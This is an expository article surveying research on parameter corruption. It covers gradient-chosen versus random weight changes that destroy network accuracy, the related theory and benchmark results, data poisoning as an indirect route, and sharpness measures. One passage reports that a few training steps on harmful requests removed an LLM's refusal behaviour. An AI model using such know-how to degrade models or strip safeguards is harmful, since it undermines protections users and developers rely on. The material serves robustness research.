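# Parameter corruption: how small changes to a trained network's weights destroy its accuracy, and what this says about data poisoning

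## Changing the weights instead of the input

Parameter corruption means changing the weights of a trained neural network directly, within a stated size limit, so that its accuracy falls as far as possible. The weights w become w + a, and the network then runs without retraining. Its counterpart, the adversarial example, is a slightly altered input that an unaltered network gets wrong, and researchers have studied it far more. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defined the problem in this form and gave practical reasons for studying it. Stored weights change after training because bits flip in memory, engineers compress and round the numbers to save space, and networks built into physical devices suffer wear and background noise. Researchers have since also used corrupted weights as a yardstick for data poisoning, where an attacker can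 change the weights only through the training data.

### Networks, losses and gradients

A classification network turns a list of numbers x (the pixel values of a picture, say) into a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of multiplication and addition, using a second, usually much longer list of numbers w, its weights or parameters. Training adjusts w on labelled examples. The network is a function of both lists, f(x; w), so a disturbance to either can change its output. People often think of it as a function of x alone because w normally stays fixed after training.

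Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly. Users care about accuracy, but it is hard to optimise directly because a tiny change in w usually leaves every answer the same. Training therefore uses a loss, usually cross-entropy, which varies smoothly and grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each number that could change. Training takes many thousands of short steps against the gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most attacks on networks, whether through inputs or weights, rely on the fact that a short step along the gradient raises the loss fastest.

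Calling a change small requires a measure of its length, called a norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. For example, the change (0.3, −0.4) has L2 norm 0.5 and L∞ norm 0.4. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a medical imaging study, lists these two norms as the common choices for changes to inputs, and researchers studying changes to weights have adopted them.

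A norm ball of radius ε is the set of all changes whose length is at most ε. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square, and in the square every entry can change by the full ε at the same time. Sun and colleagues required a corruption to have length exactly ε, while Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, mostly allowed any length up to ε. For small radii this makes little difference, because the most damaging change normally has length ε. Both definitions can also limit how many weights change.

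### Two maximisation problems

The search for an adversarial example starts from one input x with its right label y, holds w fixed, and looks for the input change η that does the most harm:

maximise L(w; x + η, y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

Ten thousand test images give ten thousand such problems, each with its own answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built an influential account of robustness on this problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They take the worst loss within the allowed changes around each data point and train the network to keep the average of these losses low.

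The quickest attack takes a single step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moved each pixel up or down by ε, following the sign of the gradient at that pixel. The multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many shorter steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses for each image clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

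Parameter corruption keeps the inputs as they are and asks for one weight change that does its harm across a whole dataset D:

maximise L(w + a; D) over all a with ‖a‖ ≤ ε,

where L(w; D) is the average loss over D. Sun and colleagues use the largest achievable rise in this loss as an index of how fragile a set of weights is.

The training objectives that defend against the two attacks, which Zhang and colleagues call "exact counterparts", have the same overall form but take the maximum and the average in opposite orders. Defending against input changes means finding the worst case for each example and then averaging, while defending against weight changes means averaging over the examples and then finding the worst case. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which describes a way of training networks against both kinds of change together, calls the input change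 a "local" worst case and the weight change a "global" one. The order matters because an attacker who could pick a different weight change for each example could do at least as much average damage as one limited to a single change, since they could always use that same change every time.

### A worked example with two weights

A minimal example is a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and no hidden layers. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂, and it outputs +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input P = (1, 1), whose correct label is +1, scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier labels it correctly.

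Under the L∞ norm, the worst change to the input lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. The score falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε, and the answer flips once ε exceeds 1/3. The worst change to the weights lowers both by ε, because both entries of P are positive. The score falls by 2ε, and the answer flips once ε exceeds 1/2. Under the L2 norm, the answer flips once the worst change exceeds 1/√5 (about 0.45) for the input and 1/√2 (about 0.71) for the weights.

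Whether weights are sturdier than inputs depends on the units of each. For example, an input of (3, 3) scores 3, and there an input change needs a radius above 1, while a weight change still needs only 1/2.

Another input, Q = (−1, 1), has the correct label −1. Its score is −2 − 1 = −3, which is correct by a wide margin. The weight change that lowers P's score most, −ε(1, 1), changes Q's score by −ε(−1 + 1) = 0 for any ε. The weight change that raises Q's score most, ε(−1, 1), likewise leaves P's score at 1. To get both answers wrong with one weight change (a₁, a₂), the attacker needs a₁ + a₂ < −1 for P and −a₁ + a₂ > 3 for Q. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives 2a₁ < −4, so the first weight has to fall by more than 2.

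| Radius ε (L∞) that the attacker must exceed | P wrong | Q wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the inputs, each separately | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Changing the weights, once for both | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

If an attacker who perturbs the inputs has a large enough radius to fool the classifier on Q, the same radius is enough to fool it on P. An attacker who perturbs the weights needs a larger radius, because a single change has to fool the classifier on both.

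In this example, the change that maximises the loss can also do less damage to accuracy than another change of the same size. An attacker who maximises the average logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, will choose −ε(1, 1) at every radius, because P is closer to being wrong and its loss rises faster. With ε = 2.1, this change raises the average loss from 0.18 to 1.64 but leaves accuracy at one half, since Q still scores −3 and is classified correctly. The change (−2.1, 1) is in the same ball and makes the network misclassify both inputs, with scores of −0.1 and +0.1, but the average loss is 0.74. Sun and colleagues maximise the loss and then measure the accuracy, so their figures measure the damage from one good attack, and another change of the same size could do more.

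Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, analyzed the same compromise in deep networks. They give an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer's weights, measured by L2 norm, that produces a chosen change in the outputs, provided the later layers are locally invertible. For several inputs at once, an exact solution exists only if the requested changes satisfy the same linear relations as the inputs' representations at that layer. Otherwise the formula gives the closest fit. The two-weight classifier has the same limitation with a third input. The input (0, 1) is half the sum of P and Q, so its score is always the average of theirs, and no choice of weights can set all three scores independently.

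### What carries over from inputs to weights

For a small enough radius ε, the loss is nearly linear in the change, so the worst change depends only on the gradient and the norm. Under L∞, the attacker moves every entry by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Under L2, the attacker moves along the gradient until the change has length ε. These rules apply to both pixels and weights, and Sun and colleagues' gradient-based corruption applies them to weights. Zhang and colleagues also applied PGD to weights. After each step, they bring the weight change back within the radius by clipping each entry under L∞ or shrinking the whole vector under L2.

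Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score like the one above to argue why small input changes do so much harm, and their explanation also applies to weights. If the input has n entries and the weights have average magnitude m, a change of ε in every entry can move the score by εmn, so the effect grows with n even though the limit on each entry stays the same. For a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the one-step attack at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. If the weights change instead and the input stays fixed, the same formula applies, with m now the average magnitude of the input's entries.

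Later theory covers input changes in more realistic architectures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in a convolutional network (the usual type for images) with random weights, one gradient step on the input changes the answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step has an L2 length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input and d is its number of entries. For an image with 10,000 entries, this is on the order of 1% of the image's length, and in general a much shorter step would not change the answer. The theorem applies to networks with fixed depth, smooth activation functions and random weights, so it does not establish whether the same is true after training.

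Guarantees about input changes can also be adapted to weight changes. Evans and Tanner adapted an earlier result by replacing sensitivity to the input with sensitivity to the weights. They show that any weight change that flips a prediction must have an L2 length of at least the prediction's margin divided by the product of √2 and a Lipschitz constant. The margin is the score of the right label minus the highest score among the other labels, and the Lipschitz constant is the most that the scores can move per unit of weight change.

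### Where the analogy breaks

The input and the weights differ greatly in their number of dimensions. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 entries, while ResNet-34, the network that Sun and colleagues attacked on ImageNet, has roughly 22 million weights. A change of 0.001 in every entry has an L2 length of about 0.4 for the picture and 4.7 for the weights. More entries give an attacker on the weights more room, but the same change has to work across all the inputs, and it is hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

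The access required differs even more. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate control of the test data from control of the model. Anyone who can submit an input to a network can submit an altered one. Knowing the weights helps, because it lets the attacker compute gradients, but some attacks need only queries. Corrupting the weights requires write access, whether granted or gained by some trick. Sun and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that an attacker with access to the stored parameters must already have breached the system's security. This weakens the case for treating parameter corruption as an everyday threat, except when it comes from hardware faults or rounding, which need no attacker. Altered weights also have wider consequences than an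 altered input, because they can spoil every answer, rather than just one, until someone restores them.

The taxonomy has no exact category for parameter corruption. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks that work through control of the model, but they assign it to the training stage, and parameter corruption alters a model that has already been trained.

Weight changes have no perceptual standard for what counts as small, and this is the hardest difference to repair. Images have at least a rough standard. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that many digital images store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to them. Mądry and colleagues choose their allowed changes to capture how similar two pictures look, and they leave better measures of similarity to future research. The standard is loose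 in practice. A change of 0.25 per pixel on a handwritten digit is plainly visible, but people can still read the digit. The change only has to leave the correct label the same, so that a new answer from the network is certainly an error.

Nobody looks at weights, so a limit on the change can't be based on whether w + a "looks like" w. It can't be based on whether the network behaves the same either, because the attacker is trying to ruin that behaviour. Some limit is still needed, because setting every weight to zero destroys any classifier. Sun and colleagues constrain the size of the change to rule out such trivial cases. The limit can be based on, for example, the size of a rounding error, the number of bits that a fault can flip, or the size of the original weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses the last of these, limiting each layer's change to a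 fraction of the length of that layer's weight vector.

### Data poisoning as the indirect route

An attacker who cannot write to the weights may still be able to influence them through data poisoning, by controlling part of the training data. The developer trains on clean and poisoned examples together, and the resulting weights w′ differ from the weights w that the clean data alone would have given. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call this an "indirect" way of rewiring a model and treat parameter corruption as the direct way. Indiscriminate data poisoning, in which the attacker tries to lower the model's overall test accuracy, is the kind closest to parameter corruption. In other kinds, the attacker targets particular classes or plants a backdoor that responds to a chosen pattern.

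The difference w′ − w is a weight change, so one can measure its length in the same norms. However, the poisoner cannot choose it freely, because it has to result from training on a mixture that still contains all the clean examples, and those examples pull the weights back towards good performance. The poisoner also has to predict the result of training while crafting the data, which takes far more computation than a gradient step on the weights.

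Lu and colleagues overwrite weights directly to explore how much damage data poisoning, the more realistic attack, could do, though they grant that direct overwriting may seem to have limited application. If poisoning moves the weights by a certain distance, it cannot raise the loss by more than the worst weight change of that length would. A gradient-based attack only estimates this limit, and training on poisoned data may be unable to produce the weights that would reach it.

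## Gradient-chosen changes against random ones

To measure how fragile a network's weights are, an experimenter has to find the most damaging change of a given size, or something close to it. Sun and colleagues compared changes that follow the gradient with changes in random directions. Random changes resemble electrical noise or rounding error, which have no target, so the comparison also shows how much more damage a deliberate change does than an accidental one of the same size.

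### The best change to first order

Sun and colleagues fix the length ε of the change a to the k weights open to attack, and they can also require that it alter at most n of those weights. They measure fragility by the largest rise in loss such a change can cause, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. For a short change, the rise is close to the sum g₁a₁ + … + gₖaₖ, where g is the gradient of the average loss over the dataset. Gradient-based corruption is the change that makes this sum as large as possible under these constraints.

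Under L2, the sum equals εG cos θ, where G is the length of the gradient and θ is the angle between the gradient and the change. The sum is largest when the change points the same way as the gradient, so a = εg/G and the estimated rise is εG. Under L∞, each weight contributes at most ε|gᵢ| to the sum, which happens when it moves by ε with the same sign as gᵢ. The estimated rise is then ε(|g₁| + … + |gₖ|). If only n weights may change, the attacker keeps the n gradient entries with the largest absolute values, treats the others as zero and applies the same rule.

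For example, if two weights have gradient (0.3, −0.4) and the radius is 0.1, the L2 rule gives the change (0.06, −0.08), which raises the loss by an estimated 0.05. The L∞ rule gives (0.1, −0.1), with an estimated rise of 0.07. If only one weight may change, both rules give (0, −0.1), with an estimated rise of 0.04.

The same reasoning works when the limit is on each weight's relative change. Changing a weight wᵢ by a small fraction uᵢ of itself adds about uᵢwᵢgᵢ to the loss, so the products wᵢgᵢ replace the gradient. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) proves that these products give the steepest first-order direction for such changes.

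For random corruption, Sun and colleagues draw k independent numbers from a normal distribution and use them in place of the gradient in the same formulas. Under L2, this makes every direction equally likely. Under L∞, every weight moves up or down at random by the full ε. With a limit of 100 weights, those 100 are also chosen at random.

### How little a random direction captures

Sun and colleagues' first theorem compares the first-order change in loss from a random L2 change with the worst case, and calls the ratio η. All directions are equally likely for the random change, so we can rotate the axes until the gradient points along the first one. The first-order change in loss is then G times a₁, the first coordinate of the random change. Dividing its size by the worst case, εG, gives η = |a₁|/ε. The squares of the k coordinates add up to ε² and all have the same average, so a₁² averages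 ε²/k and a typical η is about 1/√k.

The theorem gives the full distribution of η, whose density is proportional to (1 − x²)^((k−3)/2) for x between 0 and 1. For large k its mean is close to √(2/(πk)), which is about 1/1,250 for a million weights and about 1/5,900 for the 22 million weights of ResNet-34. Half of all random directions lower the loss to first order.

Drawing many random directions and keeping the best one hardly helps. With a million weights, the chance that a single draw reaches even 1% of the first-order worst case is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³.

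Uphill and downhill directions cancel on average, so the average rise in loss from a random change depends on the loss's curvature. Zhang and colleagues give this rise as ε²tr(H)/(2k), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr(H)/k is the average curvature across the weights. The average rise shrinks with the square of ε, while the worst-case rise shrinks only in proportion to ε.

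Sun and colleagues checked the theorem on a language model with 10,000 random changes to its weights, each of L2 length 0.0005. The loss changed by less than 0.00007 in 99.5% of the trials. For gradient-based corruption of the same length, the first-order estimate εG is a rise of 0.044, which they describe as more than 400 times larger, though it is compared with measured changes for the random corruption. Those measured changes in loss were nearly three times as large as the theorem predicts, but this discrepancy is small compared with a factor of 400.

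### When the gradient gives nearly the worst change

Beating a random direction does not make the gradient direction the worst one. The second theorem compares gradient-based corruption with the true optimum. Under L2 and with no limit on the number of weights, its proof gives

(largest possible rise) / (rise from gradient-based corruption) ≤ 1 + Mε/(2G),

where M is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. As ε shrinks, the ratio approaches 1.

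The theorem assumes that the loss is convex near w, meaning that it never curves downwards, and smooth, meaning that M is finite. Gradient-based corruption then raises the loss by at least εG, because of convexity, and no change of length ε can raise it by more than εG + Mε²/2, because of smoothness. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the bound.

Trained networks often violate the convexity assumption. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier analyses suggesting that the loss of a trained language model curves downwards in some directions. A weaker form of the theorem holds without convexity, because smoothness alone guarantees that gradient-based corruption raises the loss by at least εG − Mε²/2. The ratio therefore still approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The smoothness assumption does not hold exactly in networks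 such as ResNet-34, whose units switch on and off abruptly. The slope jumps at each switch, so no finite M can bound how fast it changes.

The theorem also requires a nonzero gradient. At an exact minimum, g is zero, the formula εg/G is undefined, and the worst short change follows the direction of greatest curvature. In practice, training stops before that point, and Chen and colleagues note that the gradient becomes small but not zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Sun and colleagues used when training ResNet-34, also pulls the weights away from the exact minimum of the loss without the penalty. But the bound divides by G, so the closer training gets to a minimum, the smaller the radius must be for the guarantee to be useful.

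The condition on ε is the hardest to meet. Under L∞, the norm in Sun and colleagues' main comparison, the last term of the bound grows to Mkε/(2G). For 22 million weights and ε = 10⁻⁴, that is 1,100 times M/G. The theorem then guarantees that gradient-based corruption achieves half of the worst possible rise only if M is below G/1,100. Sun and colleagues do not report M for their networks. Their theorem justifies the method as ε approaches zero, but experiments must show whether it works at useful radii.

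### Damage to five trained networks

Sun and colleagues trained networks of four types on five tasks, changed the weights once, and measured the test score without retraining. ResNet-34 classified images from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and from CIFAR-10, which has ten. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, translated German into English, and a small fully connected network identified the grammatical structure of sentences. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, predicted the next word. The table gives the results under L∞ when every weight may change. "Same" means within 0.1 of the original score.

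| Task and score | Undamaged | Change | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻² | ε = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 72.5 | Random | same | same | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| | | Gradient | 62.2 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 94.3 | Random | same | same | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| | | Gradient | 93.3 | 36.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Translation, BLEU | 35.33 | Random | same | same | 34.82 | 0.00 |
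| | | Gradient | 35.21 | 33.62 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Sentence structure, links correct (%) | 87.3 | Random | same | same | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| | | Gradient | same | 80.6 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Next word, log perplexity (lower is better) | 4.25 | Random | same | same | same | 4.43 |
| | | Gradient | same | same | 4.52 | 13.25 |

A gradient-chosen change of 0.001 per weight lowers the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 50 percentage points, while a random change of the same size does not measurably lower it. At 0.01, the gradient-chosen change reduces both image classifiers to chance accuracy, which is 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10.

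The advantage of gradient-chosen changes is smaller in practice than the factor of thousands in the first theorem might suggest. On ImageNet, a random change with ten times the radius does almost as much damage: accuracy is 30.3% after a random change of radius 10⁻² and 22.2% after a gradient-chosen change of radius 10⁻³. The theorem compares first-order effects, but larger random changes do damage through curvature. When every weight moves by ε, a random change raises the loss by about ε²tr(H)/2 on average, so multiplying the radius by ten multiplies the rise by a hundred. At a radius of 10⁻¹, both kinds of change destroy the accuracy of four of the five networks.

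Because ImageNet is so large, Sun and colleagues computed the attack's gradient on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. This is a fair way to look for the worst case on a fixed set of images, but it probably overstates what an attacker with other images could do. For CIFAR-10 and the language tasks, they took the gradient from the training data and measured the damage on separate test data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 94.3% to 36.1% at 10⁻³, so the main effect does not depend on using the same images for both steps. Doing so may partly explain why accuracy at 10⁻⁴ fell more on ImageNet (10.3 points) than on CIFAR-10 (1.0 point).

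Damaging the LSTM took much larger changes than damaging the other networks. Before corruption, its log perplexity was 4.25, which corresponds to a perplexity of 70, or about the uncertainty of choosing among 70 equally likely words. Gradient-based corruption at 10⁻² raised the perplexity only to about 92. Corruption at 10⁻¹ raised it to roughly 570,000, far worse than the 10,000 that would come from guessing evenly among the 10,000 words in the vocabulary. This result does not show that LSTMs are sturdier in general, because this one also differs from the other networks in its task, how it was scored and the typical size of its weights.

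The choice of norm also affects how efficient the attack is. Using the L∞ rule to move every ResNet-34 weight by 10⁻⁴, a change with an L2 length of a little under 0.5, left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 93.3%. When Sun and colleagues used the L2 rule with a length of 0.5, accuracy fell to 13.8%. The L2 rule moves each weight in proportion to its slope, while the L∞ rule moves all weights by the same amount, even those with almost no slope.

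Sun and colleagues also limited the attack to 100 weights, which in ResNet-34 is about one in 220,000. For gradient-based corruption, they chose the 100 weights with the largest gradients. On ImageNet, changing these weights by 0.1 each lowered accuracy to 67.5%, and changing them by 1 each lowered it to 0.1%. Changing 100 random weights by 1 had no measurable effect, while changing them by 10 lowered accuracy to 0.2%. In translation, changes of 1 gave a BLEU score of 0.00 for the chosen weights and 35.25 for random ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much harder to damage. Changing the chosen weights by 1 had no measurable effect, and changing them by 10 left 44.8% accuracy, against 77.1% for random weights. The LSTM kept its score until the size of the changes reached 100.

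### Which parts break first

Sun and colleagues looked for the most fragile weights by corrupting one part of a network at a time, changing at most 10 weights in each type of component. Normalisation layers were the most fragile, both in ResNet-34 and in the Transformer. These layers bring the signals inside the network to a standard range, then multiply them by learned scales and add learned shifts. Sun and colleagues suggest that a slight error in a scale or shift disrupts all the later computation. Convolution layers, which apply the same small filter all over the image, were more fragile than fully connected layers, which use each weight once per input. Word embeddings and attention layers were relatively robust, embeddings because a corrupted word vector matters only when the word occurs.

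The fixed limit of 10 weights affects this ranking. Normalisation layers hold a small share of a network's weights, but each of those weights scales or shifts a whole channel, so ten changes there can affect much more of the computation than ten changes in a large matrix. The ranking therefore describes fragility per weight, and limiting the fraction of each component's weights that may change could produce a different order.

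It is less clear how a layer's depth affects its fragility. Sun and colleagues conclude in their main text that the early layers of ResNet-34 are more fragile, but two of their figure captions state the opposite. Their detailed results, for L2 changes to 100 weights in one of four successive groups of layers, show only that the last group was the least fragile on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The order of the other three varied. On ImageNet at radius 2, accuracy was 51.6% after damage to the first group, then 56.9%, 63.0% and 64.2% for the later ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 50, accuracy was 62.2% after damage to the first group and about 30% after damage to the second or third.

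In the Transformer's decoder, which writes out the translation, the top layer was the most fragile. At radius 2, corrupting it cut the BLEU score to 1.97, while corrupting any other decoder layer left the score at 31 or higher. Sun and colleagues saw no clear trend in the encoder, which reads the source sentence. Zhang and colleagues, using a stronger attack, found the higher layers more fragile in both the encoder and the decoder. They suggest that later normalisation layers partly repair damage from lower layers.

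Random noise can give different results. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) presents a tool for injecting faults into language models and tests it on DistilBERT, a small Transformer trained to classify film reviews. Noise in layer 1 gave the lowest average accuracy and the most variable results. The paper calls for larger datasets and repeated trials before drawing firm conclusions about the effect of depth.

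### Taking many steps

Gradient-based corruption computes the gradient once, at the original weights, and makes the entire change in that direction. If the gradient changes along the way, a more damaging change exists. Zhang and colleagues search for one with their version of projected gradient descent, which starts from the original weights and makes one pass through the data, computing the gradient for each step on a new batch. The whole attack takes roughly as much computation as one gradient over the full dataset, so the improvement requires almost no extra computation.

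The table compares the two attacks at equal radii on networks without special training. In the detection task, PASCAL VOC, a network must find objects in photographs.

| Task and score | Undamaged | Norm and radius | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 94.5 | L2, 0.1 | 82.8 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 94.5 | L∞, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| Object detection, mean precision (%) | 74.9 | L∞, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 70.8 | 72.3 |
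| Object detection, mean precision (%) | 74.9 | L∞, 10⁻⁴ | 52.0 | 43.6 |
| English to Vietnamese, BLEU | 30.64 | L∞, 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 30.03 | 6.66 |
| German to English, BLEU | 35.32 | L2, 0.2 | 34.61 | 32.66 |

The most striking result is the Vietnamese one, where a single step barely affects the translator but many steps within the same radius ruin it. A network that survives gradient-based corruption may therefore still have a disastrous change close by, and Sun and colleagues' scores understate how fragile their networks were. But for object detection at the smaller radius, the single step did slightly more damage, possibly because each of the many steps relies on a noisy gradient from a small batch.

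The gap between gradient-chosen and random changes also widens. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight, and accuracy stayed at 92.5%. Their multi-step attack reduced it to 62.6% while moving no weight by more than a hundredth of that standard deviation.

One set of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When the multi-step attack could change only 100 weights, by at most 0.0005 each, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 12.8%. Yet the attack that could change every weight, within an L2 radius of 0.02, left accuracy at 94.0%, even though that radius includes the first change, whose L2 length is at most 0.005. The same mismatch occurs in all four tasks. Either the unrestricted search missed much more damaging changes nearby, or the restricted runs exceeded their limit. If the search missed them, even the multi-step figures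 greatly underestimate the worst possible loss of accuracy.

### Large language models

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on three language models with seven or eight billion weights each, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They scored the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. First they moved the weights in a random direction. Qwen2.5-7B's scores stayed at 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 in general knowledge under noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.0015 per weight. Its programming score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at a standard deviation of 0.004, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call this flat region with steep sides a basin.

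The experiment then used repeated gradient steps to search for the most harmful weight change of the same length. Every score for all three models collapsed at the smallest distance plotted. The harmful radius is therefore smaller than that distance, but the experiment does not show by how much.

The basin grew with the size of the model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, while the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Sun and colleagues' first theorem doesn't explain this growth, because it concerns changes of fixed total length, whereas the total length of noise with a fixed size per weight increases with the number of weights.

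Part of the flatness comes from Chen and colleagues scoring each answer as right or wrong. When they instead used the probability that the model gives to the right text, performance changed smoothly with distance. They argue that scoring can't fully explain the flatness, because inside the basin the models often phrased their answers differently and still reached the right result.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar contrast in unlearning, which means editing a model to remove particular knowledge. The study added random noise to about ten billion weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a change with an L2 norm of about 404. This was close to the 443 measured for a targeted unlearning method, but the noise did not make the model unlearn.

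Chen and colleagues also tested directions from further training, rescaled to the same length as the random ones. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a later official version behaved much like a random one. The direction from ten training steps on harmful requests quickly destroyed the model's tendency to refuse them, while the model's scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up about as well as under random noise.

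## Why the same radius can be large or small

The same change to the weights can ruin one network and barely affect another that gives identical outputs. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit and two weights, u and v, and computes v·max(0, ux). With either u = v = 1 or u = 100 and v = 0.01, it outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Lowering v by 0.01 reduces the output by 1% in the first case and to zero in the second.

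The loss also rises by very different amounts in the two versions. Suppose the right output for x = 1 is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Moving the weights a short distance ε in the worst direction raises the loss by about (u² + v²)ε²/2. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.0001 in the first version and 0.5 in the second. Researchers call a minimum of the loss flat if the loss rises little under such a move and sharp if it rises a lot, so the second version is 5,000 times sharper. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that in simple networks of this kind the equivalent minima form connected valleys, each with a single flattest point. For positive u and v, that point is u = v = 1.

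If electrical noise of a fixed size disturbs every weight, the second version really is more fragile, and an engineer should prefer the first. Sharpness misleads people when they treat it as a property of the function the network computes, for example by using it to predict accuracy on new data.

### Sharpening a network without changing its answers

The same trick works in any network of rectifiers, units that output max(0, z), because multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves every output of the network unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this rescaling to argue against three common definitions of flatness.

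One definition of flatness uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays almost constant. That region extends along the whole valley of equivalent networks, so its volume is infinite for every minimum, and all minima are equally flat by this definition. Another definition uses the curvature of the loss. Rescaling divides the curvature with respect to the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights by α². Unless the curvature is zero in every direction, a suitable α therefore makes it arbitrarily large.

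The remaining definition, ε-sharpness, is the largest rise in loss within an L2 distance ε, divided by one plus the original loss. Its numerator is essentially Sun and colleagues' index of fragility, so the argument also applies to parameter corruption. Dinh and colleagues scale down the first layer's weights until their L2 norm is ε and scale up the second layer's to compensate, which leaves the network's output unchanged. A change of size ε can then set the first layer to zero, making the network give the same output for every input. So for any radius, however small, a rectifier network has an equally accurate rescaled version that a corruption of that size can reduce to a constant output.

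*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) argues in response that rescaling two layers can make a flat minimum sharp but can't make every sharp minimum flat, because it leaves the ratio of curvatures within a layer unchanged. Normalisation layers weaken this argument. In a ResNet, a normalisation layer cancels any overall change of scale in the convolution before it, so multiplying that convolution's weights by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answers but makes a weight change of fixed size there matter 1,000 times less. Dinh and colleagues prove a similar result for weight normalisation, which stores each weight vector's length and direction separately.

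They conclude that a claim about flatness means little unless it specifies how the network represents its function, but not that flatness is useless. They make the same point about inputs, since rescaling or other preprocessing changes the size of the input gradient.

### Relative and adaptive measures

The relative radius ε_w, which Lu and colleagues use, is the length of the change divided by the length of the weights. Dividing in this way can make the problem worse when it is applied to a whole network. In the one-unit example, lowering v by 0.01 is a relative change of 0.7% in the first version and only 0.01% in the second, even though the second loses its entire output.

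*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* sets a separate limit for each layer, which solves the problem in this example because each weight is its own layer. But rescaling can also act on single units within a layer. If a layer has two weights, 1 and 100, belonging to different units, then 1% of the layer's length is about 1, enough to reduce the smaller weight to zero. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that in a network that fits its training data perfectly, sending one unit's scale factor towards zero or infinity makes the total curvature grow without limit.

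Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each weight change by up to an amount proportional to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain why this answers the rescaling objection in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. If rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it also multiplies the allowed change by c, so the allowed corruptions produce exactly the same set of functions as before. If each weight in the one-unit network falls by 1%, the output falls to 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of its original value in both versions.

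Under this measure, a weight of zero cannot change, and no weight can change sign at a radius below 1. The right measure depends on what causes the fault. This one suits floating-point rounding, where the error grows roughly with the size of the number, but not noise of a fixed size.

Adaptive sharpness also doesn't correct for the scale of a classifier's final scores. Once a classifier labels all its training data correctly, enlarging these scores lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted label. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing the scores by their standard deviation. Lu and colleagues use the same kind of scaling in the other direction, halving target weights to make them easier to reach by poisoning.

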